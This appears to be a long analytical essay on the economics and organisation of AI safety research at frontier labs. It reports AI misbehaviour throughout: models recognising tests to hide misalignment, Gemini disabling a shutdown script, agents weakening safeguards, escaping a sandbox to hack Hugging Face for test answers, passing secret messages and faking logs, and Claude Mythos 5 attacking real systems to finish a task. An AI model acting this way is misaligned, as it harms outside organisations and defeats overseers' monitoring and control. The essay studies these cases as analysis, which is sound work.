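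Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure total effort. One week also can't reveal a trend, and "safety" covers more than alignment. If Anthropic published the same figure every quarter, outsiders could at least see whether safety's share falls when processors are scarce. Anthropic has discussed reserving computing power for safety work, so that slow projects would not have to justify their use of it every week.

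### Why one interpretability team changed course

Researchers can also give up slow work even when they still have the computing power to do it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in 2025 and explained its reasons in unusual detail.

The team had hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. A model's internal numbers, called activations, are hard to read because a single one usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to rewrite a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

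x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

Each d is a pattern of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as a famous bridge or an insecure line of code. Each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training keeps the error small while pushing most of the f's to zero. If the error were zero and every pattern were interpretable, a researcher could read the activations as a short list of concepts.

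The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), team leader Neel Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year. The researchers kept improving their scores for reconstructing activations, but they didn't know what the improvements were useful for. They then began testing SAEs on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. In March 2025 the team published negative results and made SAEs a lower priority.

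SAEs were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or place. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods usually worked better. Another group found SAEs better at detecting personal information, but they did worse than simpler methods on text that was all in English.

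A case at Anthropic made a strong impression on Nanda. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. When they subtracted the difference while the model was running, misaligned behavior returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the subtraction might have introduced ideas about misbehavior that the model would not otherwise have acted on. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened.

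In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering in favor of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. The researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that should indicate progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they are supposed to check whether they are making progress and look for a task that would prove it.

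The simplest method may be to read a model's written reasoning and change its instructions, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutting down took priority over finishing its math problems, it always complied.

The team gave several reasons for the change. Progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed it, and SAEs still left a large error that showed no sign of going away. Newer models also did things worth studying that earlier ones hadn't, such as recognizing tests. Existing methods worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. Finally, the team wanted results soon enough to matter if AGI came early, though it said it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

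In his talk, Nanda described the old hope as reverse-engineering a model so completely that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. The team gave up that hope, and its new approach can provide only evidence about deception. The team also stopped treating very small models as a good place to start exploring, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. It answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up, and said it felt great about its chances of helping AGI go well.

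### Newton, Darwin and two weeks

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, objected in a comment below the essay that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. He also feared that work on proxy tasks might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. For example, someone trying to make models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use could end up mainly demonstrating that they behave differently.

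Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Shah thought that engineering work on alignment as a whole reduces risk substantially, even if no one can know in advance that it will succeed. Ngo was much less sure that such work helps at all without a deeper understanding of intelligence, though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than many other kinds of safety work. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

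Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because nobody counts the curious people whose questions led nowhere. Bell Labs is a fairer comparison, and it supports both sides. Claude Shannon's information theory grew out of practical problems, much as the team would recommend, but he worked on it for years, and a two-week check would have suited that work poorly. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much to do. It thinks interpretability researchers do too much undirected research because they enjoy it.

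The team acknowledges a weakness in its proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would pass a test full of such admissions but miss a model that plans its lies carefully. Researchers can therefore make steady progress toward a measurable target while working on the wrong problem.

### Product pressure, short timelines or disappointing results

The reason the team changed course affects what to expect. If Google wanted help with its products, the change repeats the history of the old labs. If the team was responding to short AI timelines, the change is something new, and if it was responding to disappointing results, the change is ordinary science.

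| Cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Product pressure | Managers choose the tasks, and work with no use in Gemini loses staff and processors | The team says it has a lot of autonomy, and researchers outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach |
| Short timelines | Researchers who expect AGI later keep trying to reverse-engineer models | The team gives short timelines as a reason, but says they aren't necessary to its argument |
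| Disappointing results | The team drops methods where they fail and keeps them where they work | It cut back on SAEs months before announcing the wider change, and still recommends them for open-ended discovery |

The order of events favors disappointing results as the explanation. The team's statement that it doesn't need to prove itself useful to Google is weak evidence, since its members would probably say so either way. Support from outsiders is stronger evidence because they had no Google product to protect. Commercial pressure also hasn't pushed every company the same way. In the same week, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the more ambitious aim.

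A better test would examine a slow project with good early results and no use in Gemini. If it kept its staff and processors, product pressure would look unimportant. If it lost them while a less promising project for Gemini kept its own, disappointing results could not explain the loss. To test the effect of timelines separately, one could ask researchers when they expect AGI and check whether those who expect it later had stayed with reverse-engineering. Google hasn't published the data needed for either test.

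The team's work since the announcement fits more than one explanation. Later in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for studying Google's openly available Gemma models, so it had not abandoned SAEs. In January 2026, members of the team and colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*. A probe is a small classifier for detecting a known concept in a model's activations, in this case a sign that someone is trying to use Gemini for a cyberattack. Earlier probes worked on short texts but often failed on very long ones, so the researchers designed versions that worked better on long texts. Google used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

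A product manager would have asked for this kind of work, but the team's own reasoning also leads to it. Researchers who want quick feedback need current models to experiment on, and the most capable current models are the company's products. So money and talent can move towards work that products use even if no manager orders it. The team's work on test recognition is still aimed at future models, but it now gets feedback sooner.

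### When AI does the research

Short horizons might do less harm to slow research if AI systems could do much of it quickly. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs for problems (79 per cent), but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code to run models for users. Part of the increase since March may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

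Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, instead measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The paper estimates that share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, and Claude judged how much of the work AI was doing. Claude did none of the measured kinds of work entirely by itself.

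The two percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to judge which company is ahead. The nonprofit METR came closer to measuring the effect on progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark results were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks, and faster progress on those may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming a problem.

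The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97 per cent of a measured gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The comparison was uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times the two researchers' combined hours. But the agents' computing cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, and few companies could hire safety researchers at that rate.

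Much long-horizon alignment work lacks a score like the one the agents in that experiment had to improve, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether a method for supervising a far more capable system would work. In the September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacles to progress.

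Suppose researchers on a ten-year project spend six years writing code and running experiments, and four deciding what to study and whether to believe the results. If AI agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. At a 12 per cent annual discount rate, a payoff of 100 at the end is then worth about 59 today instead of 32, so even this limited help makes the project much easier to defend. But human judgement now takes up 87 per cent of the time, so making the agents even faster would save little more time.

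Agents may not lack judgement for long. According to The Rundown AI, people at OpenAI said that humans had come up with the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, though others still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Checking large numbers of plausible results also takes time. In October, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and people agree on what counts as an error in mathematics.

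Using AI agents for alignment research is also difficult because the agents themselves may need checking. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent that did this while studying how to supervise agents could spoil the research it was supposed to speed up.

Agents also use a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of it a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey at the company, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the best agents. AI can therefore make research labor cheaper while leaving alignment researchers more dependent on whoever allocates the processors. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research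 computing, twice the share of safety work.

Better agents also give people a reason to wait. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also work on alignment. A manager who believes this may see little reason to start a five-year project now if an agent could finish it in months after 2028. Google DeepMind already recommends waiting when current models offer no good way to study a problem, as with future models that might reason in numbers instead of words. Waiting is sensible if the research can still be finished in time, but it is a poor plan for research that people would need before they could trust the agents.

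### The forecasts when payoffs are near

Short time horizons change but don't overturn the first forecast, that money moves to work that products use. They make alignment research easier to defend as an investment, but they also raise the price of computing power and push researchers towards problems they can test on current models. Total effort may still grow. The workweeks OpenAI counted as contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. That count doesn't separate long-horizon work from the rest.

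The fourth forecast, that insulated groups' results go unused, is less likely to hold for researchers who choose their problems this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers say they have a lot of freedom, and their probes still reached Gemini. Product staff can adopt a method that works on today's flagship model far more easily than a theory about its successors.

Short horizons have little direct effect on absorption or publication, the subjects of the second and third forecasts. They may make absorption easier to accept, since the interpretability team says it doesn't much care what anyone calls it, as long as its members work on important problems.

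The fifth forecast, slow decline, seems to overestimate how long decline takes. Bell Labs' research staff shrank over most of two decades, whereas Google DeepMind's team changed its main aim in about a year, with no loss of market power or investor revolt to prompt it. A company that defends alignment research by promising results in three years also has to deliver some. If powerful AI is repeatedly delayed, the expected payoff moves further away and its present value falls from 71 back towards 18.

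## Research that prevents harm instead of producing inventions

Those figures measure the payoff from research as income, like the money Xerox made from copiers. Successful alignment research may bring in no money. Its benefit may be preventing an accident, and many of the people it protects may have no dealings with the company. This affects how much a company gains from the research and whether it loses anything when rivals use it.

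### What an avoided accident is worth to a company

A company that considers only its finances should value a safety result like this:

value to the company = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident without the result, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the part of the loss that the company would bear. Harm to outsiders adds to L only if the company has to pay for it, for example because victims sue, regulators impose fines or restrict its products, or customers leave. The company's leaders might also count the harm because they care about the victims.

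Suppose an AI system might cause an accident that does $20 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $2 billion. A $50 million research project would reduce the chance of the accident from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The company's expected gain is 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so a company that considers only its own finances would turn the project down to avoid a $30 million loss. Society as a whole would gain 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the project's cost.

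The transistor was also worth far more to the world than to AT&T, but AT&T's own use of it was enough to justify the work. In the accident example, the company's own gain doesn't cover the cost.

The problem gets worse as accidents get larger, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least nine-tenths of it. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Much long-horizon alignment work is meant to prevent disasters on that scale, so a company's financial reasons to pay for it are weakest where the harm would be worst. Its founders may still want to fund the work, since a large enough disaster could kill them too.

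### When a company gains from its rivals' safety

Spillout costs a company money when rivals use its findings to win customers, but spillout from safety research can benefit the company. An accident at one AI company may bring new regulation and public hostility to all of them, so each has some interest in the others' safety.

Let q be the chance that a rival has an accident, and B the loss to company 0 from the backlash. The expected loss is Bq, so the company's payoff includes the term −Bq. One more unit of shared safety research, r₀, changes that term by −B(∂q/∂r₀), which is positive because the research lowers q. If B is 100 and sharing a method cuts the rival's risk from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, the company's expected loss falls from 5 to 3, so it gains 2 by giving the method away.

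The gain disappears if the method also helps the rival compete. Suppose customers choose between the two companies partly on safety, and the rival takes sales worth 3 from the company once its product is equally reliable. Sharing then leaves the company worse off by 1 (2 − 3). The same happens if the method makes the rival's model more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots.

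*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about why AI companies keep safety findings private, notes that some safety methods also make a model more useful. Its example is a reliable way to stop reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The essay also cites interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues conducted at self-driving car companies, where staff regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and one called data "the new gold". Avoiding crashes is central to the product at these companies because passengers care a great deal about crashes and regulators keep unsafe cars off the road.

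A company should therefore guard its fixes for faults that customers notice and be more willing to share ways of preventing rare disasters, which few customers consider when they choose a chatbot. Long-horizon alignment work is mostly disaster prevention, at least until someone finds a use for it in a product.

This reasoning assumes that a rival's accident would hurt the company. The accident might instead help, if the company had the best safety record and frightened customers moved to it. There was some evidence for both possibilities in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, quoted the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead as saying that trust in frontier models had eroded, which suggests that the incidents hurt frontier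 developers as a group. Moorhead also said that security now counted for more when businesses chose technology suppliers, which would reward the safest company.

Politicians mostly blamed the industry as a whole. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) criticised "the industry's testing norms" and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Such rules would also bind companies whose models had behaved well. So B was probably positive in political terms that summer, though nobody has measured its size.

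### How nuclear operators shared their safety methods

American nuclear power companies faced the same problem after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the federal regulator stopped licensing new reactors for months, and companies with good records met the same public hostility as the plant's owner. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

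The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each plant, including engineers on loan from other power companies. It also shares reports of near misses so that every plant can learn from them. INPO rates each plant and tells the industry's chief executives the results in private. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at a badly run plant could ruin the owners of well-run ones. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's harsh criticism of the owner then helped force out the company's top executives.

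The industry's safety record improved considerably over the next two decades. The regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

AI companies would find this arrangement harder to copy. Most power companies had local monopolies, so a safer plant in Georgia took no customers from one in Ohio. Federal law also required all operators to contribute if the damage from a disaster exceeded the owner's insurance. And INPO's advice carried extra weight because a regulator could close plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents.

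The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't mention methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is. The forum also has nothing like INPO's inspections.

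INPO's private ratings show that companies can share safety knowledge without publishing it. This complicates the third forecast, that companies publish less as their rivals gain more from it. A company that wants its competitors to avoid accidents can send them a method directly without making it available to academics or the public.

### Successes that nobody sees and findings that nobody wants

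A Bell Labs scientist could show a director a transistor, but an alignment researcher whose work has prevented an accident has nothing similar to show. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much. Suppose research cuts the chance of a serious accident from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent. The company's chance of going ten years without an accident is then 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰), compared with 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰) without the research. Ten years without an accident is the most likely outcome either way, so a finance chief can't tell from those years whether the research achieved anything.

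Near misses and tests provide some evidence sooner. If a new training method makes a model misbehave half as often in a simulated emergency, the team can report that reduction. But models increasingly detect tests, and the company has to trust that the simulation resembles a real emergency.

A safety finding can delay a launch. At worst, PARC's inventions became products that Xerox failed to sell, and none gave the company a reason to take its copier off the market. If an alignment team finds that a finished model deceives its users, it is asking colleagues to give up weeks of sales and perhaps a lead over a competitor. Managers can easily tolerate a team that uses 5 per cent of the company's computing power and never delays a release, but they will value it less once it starts finding problems that take a month to fix.

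Sometimes a company is financially better off not knowing about a danger. A finding helps anyone who sues, and it may also create a legal duty to report the danger. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that badly designed rules can add to this problem. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to look less carefully.

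Bad news is also easy to withhold. A company has to sell or use an invention to profit from it, but it can find and fix a fault in its model without telling anyone. If the fix is too expensive, the company has even more reason to keep quiet, because critics would ask why it hadn't fixed the fault.

### What former staff say about publication

Some evidence, mostly from current and former employees, suggests that companies withhold safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff looking for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was right. The former employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company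 told Transformer that optimistic claims about AI had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

Other accounts of OpenAI, collected in *On closed-door AI safety research*, are more mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people were working on safety but that most of their work went unpublished. Steven Adler had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao thought that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to such risks, but conceded that other employees might feel more pressure than he did. A former member of the technical staff said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. A former policy researcher said that over the years it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

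These people may all be describing the company accurately. They worked on different subjects at different times, and someone with a technical method to publish would meet less resistance than someone with a warning. Fear of bad publicity explains that pattern better than the economists' spillout term does. A rival gains more from a method than from a warning, so a company that feared helping rivals should hold back the method first.

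Both fears seem to matter at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and required authors to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini's capabilities or safety look worse than a rival's. The new rules covered research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers DeepMind held back.

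Two Anthropic employees described a more open policy. One said in late 2023 that Anthropic would publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both still worked there, so they had more reason than the former OpenAI staff to speak well of their employer.

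Labs also have good reasons for secrecy. A paper that explains how to get around a released model's safeguards helps criminals. A method for understanding a model's internals may show other companies how to make their models more capable. Early results can cause false alarms, and after a few of those, people would be less likely to believe a real warning. Some researchers worry that future models will train on papers about misbehaving AI and learn to expect such behavior of themselves. According to the essay, more ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

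A missing paper is therefore weak evidence about motives. A better test is a case where several companies had similar bad news at about the same time, and outsiders later found out what each did with it.

### The break-ins of 2026

One such case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack.

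Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test, KQED reported. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its findings six days after discovering the incidents and urged other companies to search their own records.

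Irregular had also tested models for Meta and Google, and a similar error had connected those to the internet.

| Company | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI then took responsibility |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic searched its records and published what it found |
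| Meta | Broke into one outside company's systems | The Information reported the break-in, and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins in September, and Google confirmed them |

Google had known about the hacks since late July, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it identified the target as real, that the hacks had caused no damage, and that the affected companies had been notified. It did not think the hacks required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). That view is defensible because Anthropic had already described the same kind of fault, but anyone counting such incidents would have missed these for about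 seven weeks.

The four companies' choices are roughly what one would expect from their circumstances. OpenAI's victim had already spoken publicly. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and was about to sell shares, so it could have been very expensive if a journalist had later uncovered a break-in. Meta and Google had less to gain from speaking first. Anthropic's mission may also explain its choice, and this case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

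Anthropic's September assessment is harder to explain as reputation management. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that description and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

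In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. To test whether that belief explained its actions, the researchers restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

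Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, though Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behavior. The company admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

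A competitor's sales staff could quote much of this, but the assessment also contains points in Anthropic's favor. Newer models did better, the models had not tried to hide what they did, and the safeguards on released products would probably have stopped most of the attacks. Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and confidential records, so outsiders should be able to check the account.

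OpenAI was less open with its investigators. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Their report still contained damaging facts, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A company can therefore publish bad news about its models while protecting its managers from scrutiny.

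Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that reveals more attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic faced weeks of questions about incidents that Google avoided discussing until September.

### How state laws put a price on harm

Law can correct this by requiring every company to disclose, and it can raise L by making companies pay for harm to outsiders. Three American states have passed laws about catastrophic risk from AI, which they define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model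 with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, came first. Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and every three months send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from its internal use of models. The law prohibits materially false statements about these risks. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, have similar requirements. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

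| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

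The fines barely change L. At the third-quarter revenue Mowshowitz reported, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York cut its maximum penalties from the original $10 million and $30 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A California company that retaliates against a whistleblower risks only $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

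Reporting duties could matter more than fines, but they cover very little. The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as one involving death, injury or a realized catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", but that was before METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked their logs, which looks a lot like deception. A lawyer could still argue that an attack with limited damage and no injuries didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part of the definition to satisfy.

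Incident reports that companies file with California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymized annual summary. Companies therefore risk less by being honest, but the reports do little to make customers or voters hold them responsible.

Illinois's audit probably does more to change behavior. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But companies write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

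These laws give alignment teams some useful work. A framework has to cover the risk that a model escapes oversight while the company is using it internally, and somebody has to assess that risk for each new model. But the assessments concern models that already exist, and none of the three laws requires a company to study how people could supervise much more capable systems.

The laws may soon become stricter. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to require companies to monitor models during development and strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required audits. New York's financial regulator can also write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

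Stricter law can give companies a reason not to share safety methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company that expects tougher rules might keep its best methods to itself, so that it can comply while its rivals struggle. Sharing a method could then cost the company money again, because it would give up a competitive advantage. Regulators could avoid this by also requiring companies to share their safety methods.

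### Forecasts for research that prevents harm

The third forecast, that publication falls as rivals gain from it, needs the biggest change. It should still hold for safety methods that attract customers or make models more capable. A company has a reason to share ways to prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry, but it may do so in private, so the number of published papers could fall while sharing increases. A company may also not publish warnings about its own models, even though rivals gain nothing from them. Law and the risk of exposure affect whether it publishes those warnings more than competition does.

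The first forecast, that money moves to work that products use, holds, though a company will also pay for work that regulators, auditors and courts demand. Most of that work is testing and monitoring current models, so the extra money may go to safety teams in general and do little for long-horizon alignment work.

The fourth forecast, that insulated groups' results go unused, may come true for a different reason. Xerox's managers didn't know what to do with a personal computer, whereas an AI company's managers may understand a safety finding and ignore it because it would delay a launch. Closer contact with product staff solved some of the old labs' problems, but it would make this one worse, because researchers who report to the head of a product will find it harder to argue for delaying it. The second forecast, that companies absorb separate groups, is no less likely, but absorption harms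 safety research more than it harmed chemistry at DuPont.

Accidents may affect the timing of cuts more than the fifth forecast implies. That forecast is for slow decline after a company loses market power or comes under pressure from investors. Nuclear operators set up INPO within months of Three Mile Island, and OpenAI and Anthropic both assigned more people to safety work after the break-ins of 2026. Support that arrives after an accident can fade during a long quiet period, even if the company is still rich and its investors are patient.

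## What has happened to separate safety teams so far

In July 2026, OpenAI placed all its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research. Later that month it found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it then put more people on safety work. A company can therefore spend more on safety while its separate safety teams disappear. Journalists mostly count teams because a team has a name, a leader and a closing date, whereas outsiders can rarely see how much long-horizon alignment work a company funds.

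### How absorption works

Absorption rarely costs anyone a job. It changes who chooses the work, who hands out the computing power and who hears about a disagreement.

A hypothetical team of ten studies how people could supervise AI systems that don't exist yet. Its leader picks the projects, controls a fixed share of the company's processors and reports to the chief executive. The company then moves the team into a research unit of 200 people. The ten keep their salaries and, at first, their projects, but the head of the unit now sets the priorities, and that person's reputation depends on the next model. When processors run short, the team competes for them with colleagues whose experiments will improve that model. If the team loses, it can't appeal to anyone above the head of the unit. Then a launch falls behind schedule, a manager asks a few of the ten to help, and they agree because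 the work is useful and people thank them for it. The research on future systems eventually stops without anyone cancelling it, because no product unit asks for it and nobody has time for it.

Long projects are most at risk because they face more reviews. Suppose a project has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each budget review. If a separate team gets its budget once a year, a four-year project faces four reviews and has an 81 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.95⁴). If a research unit reallocates its processors every quarter, the project faces sixteen reviews and its chance falls to 44 per cent (0.95¹⁶), even if no reviewer is hostile to it.

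The ten also gain two advantages that the researchers at Xerox PARC didn't have. They can try a method on the company's main model while it is still in training, and they hear about a planned release early enough to influence it.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

| Team | Dates | Duties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Finding ways to control AI much more capable than people | Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI spread the work across its research teams |
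| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | The leader resigned, and other teams took over its work |
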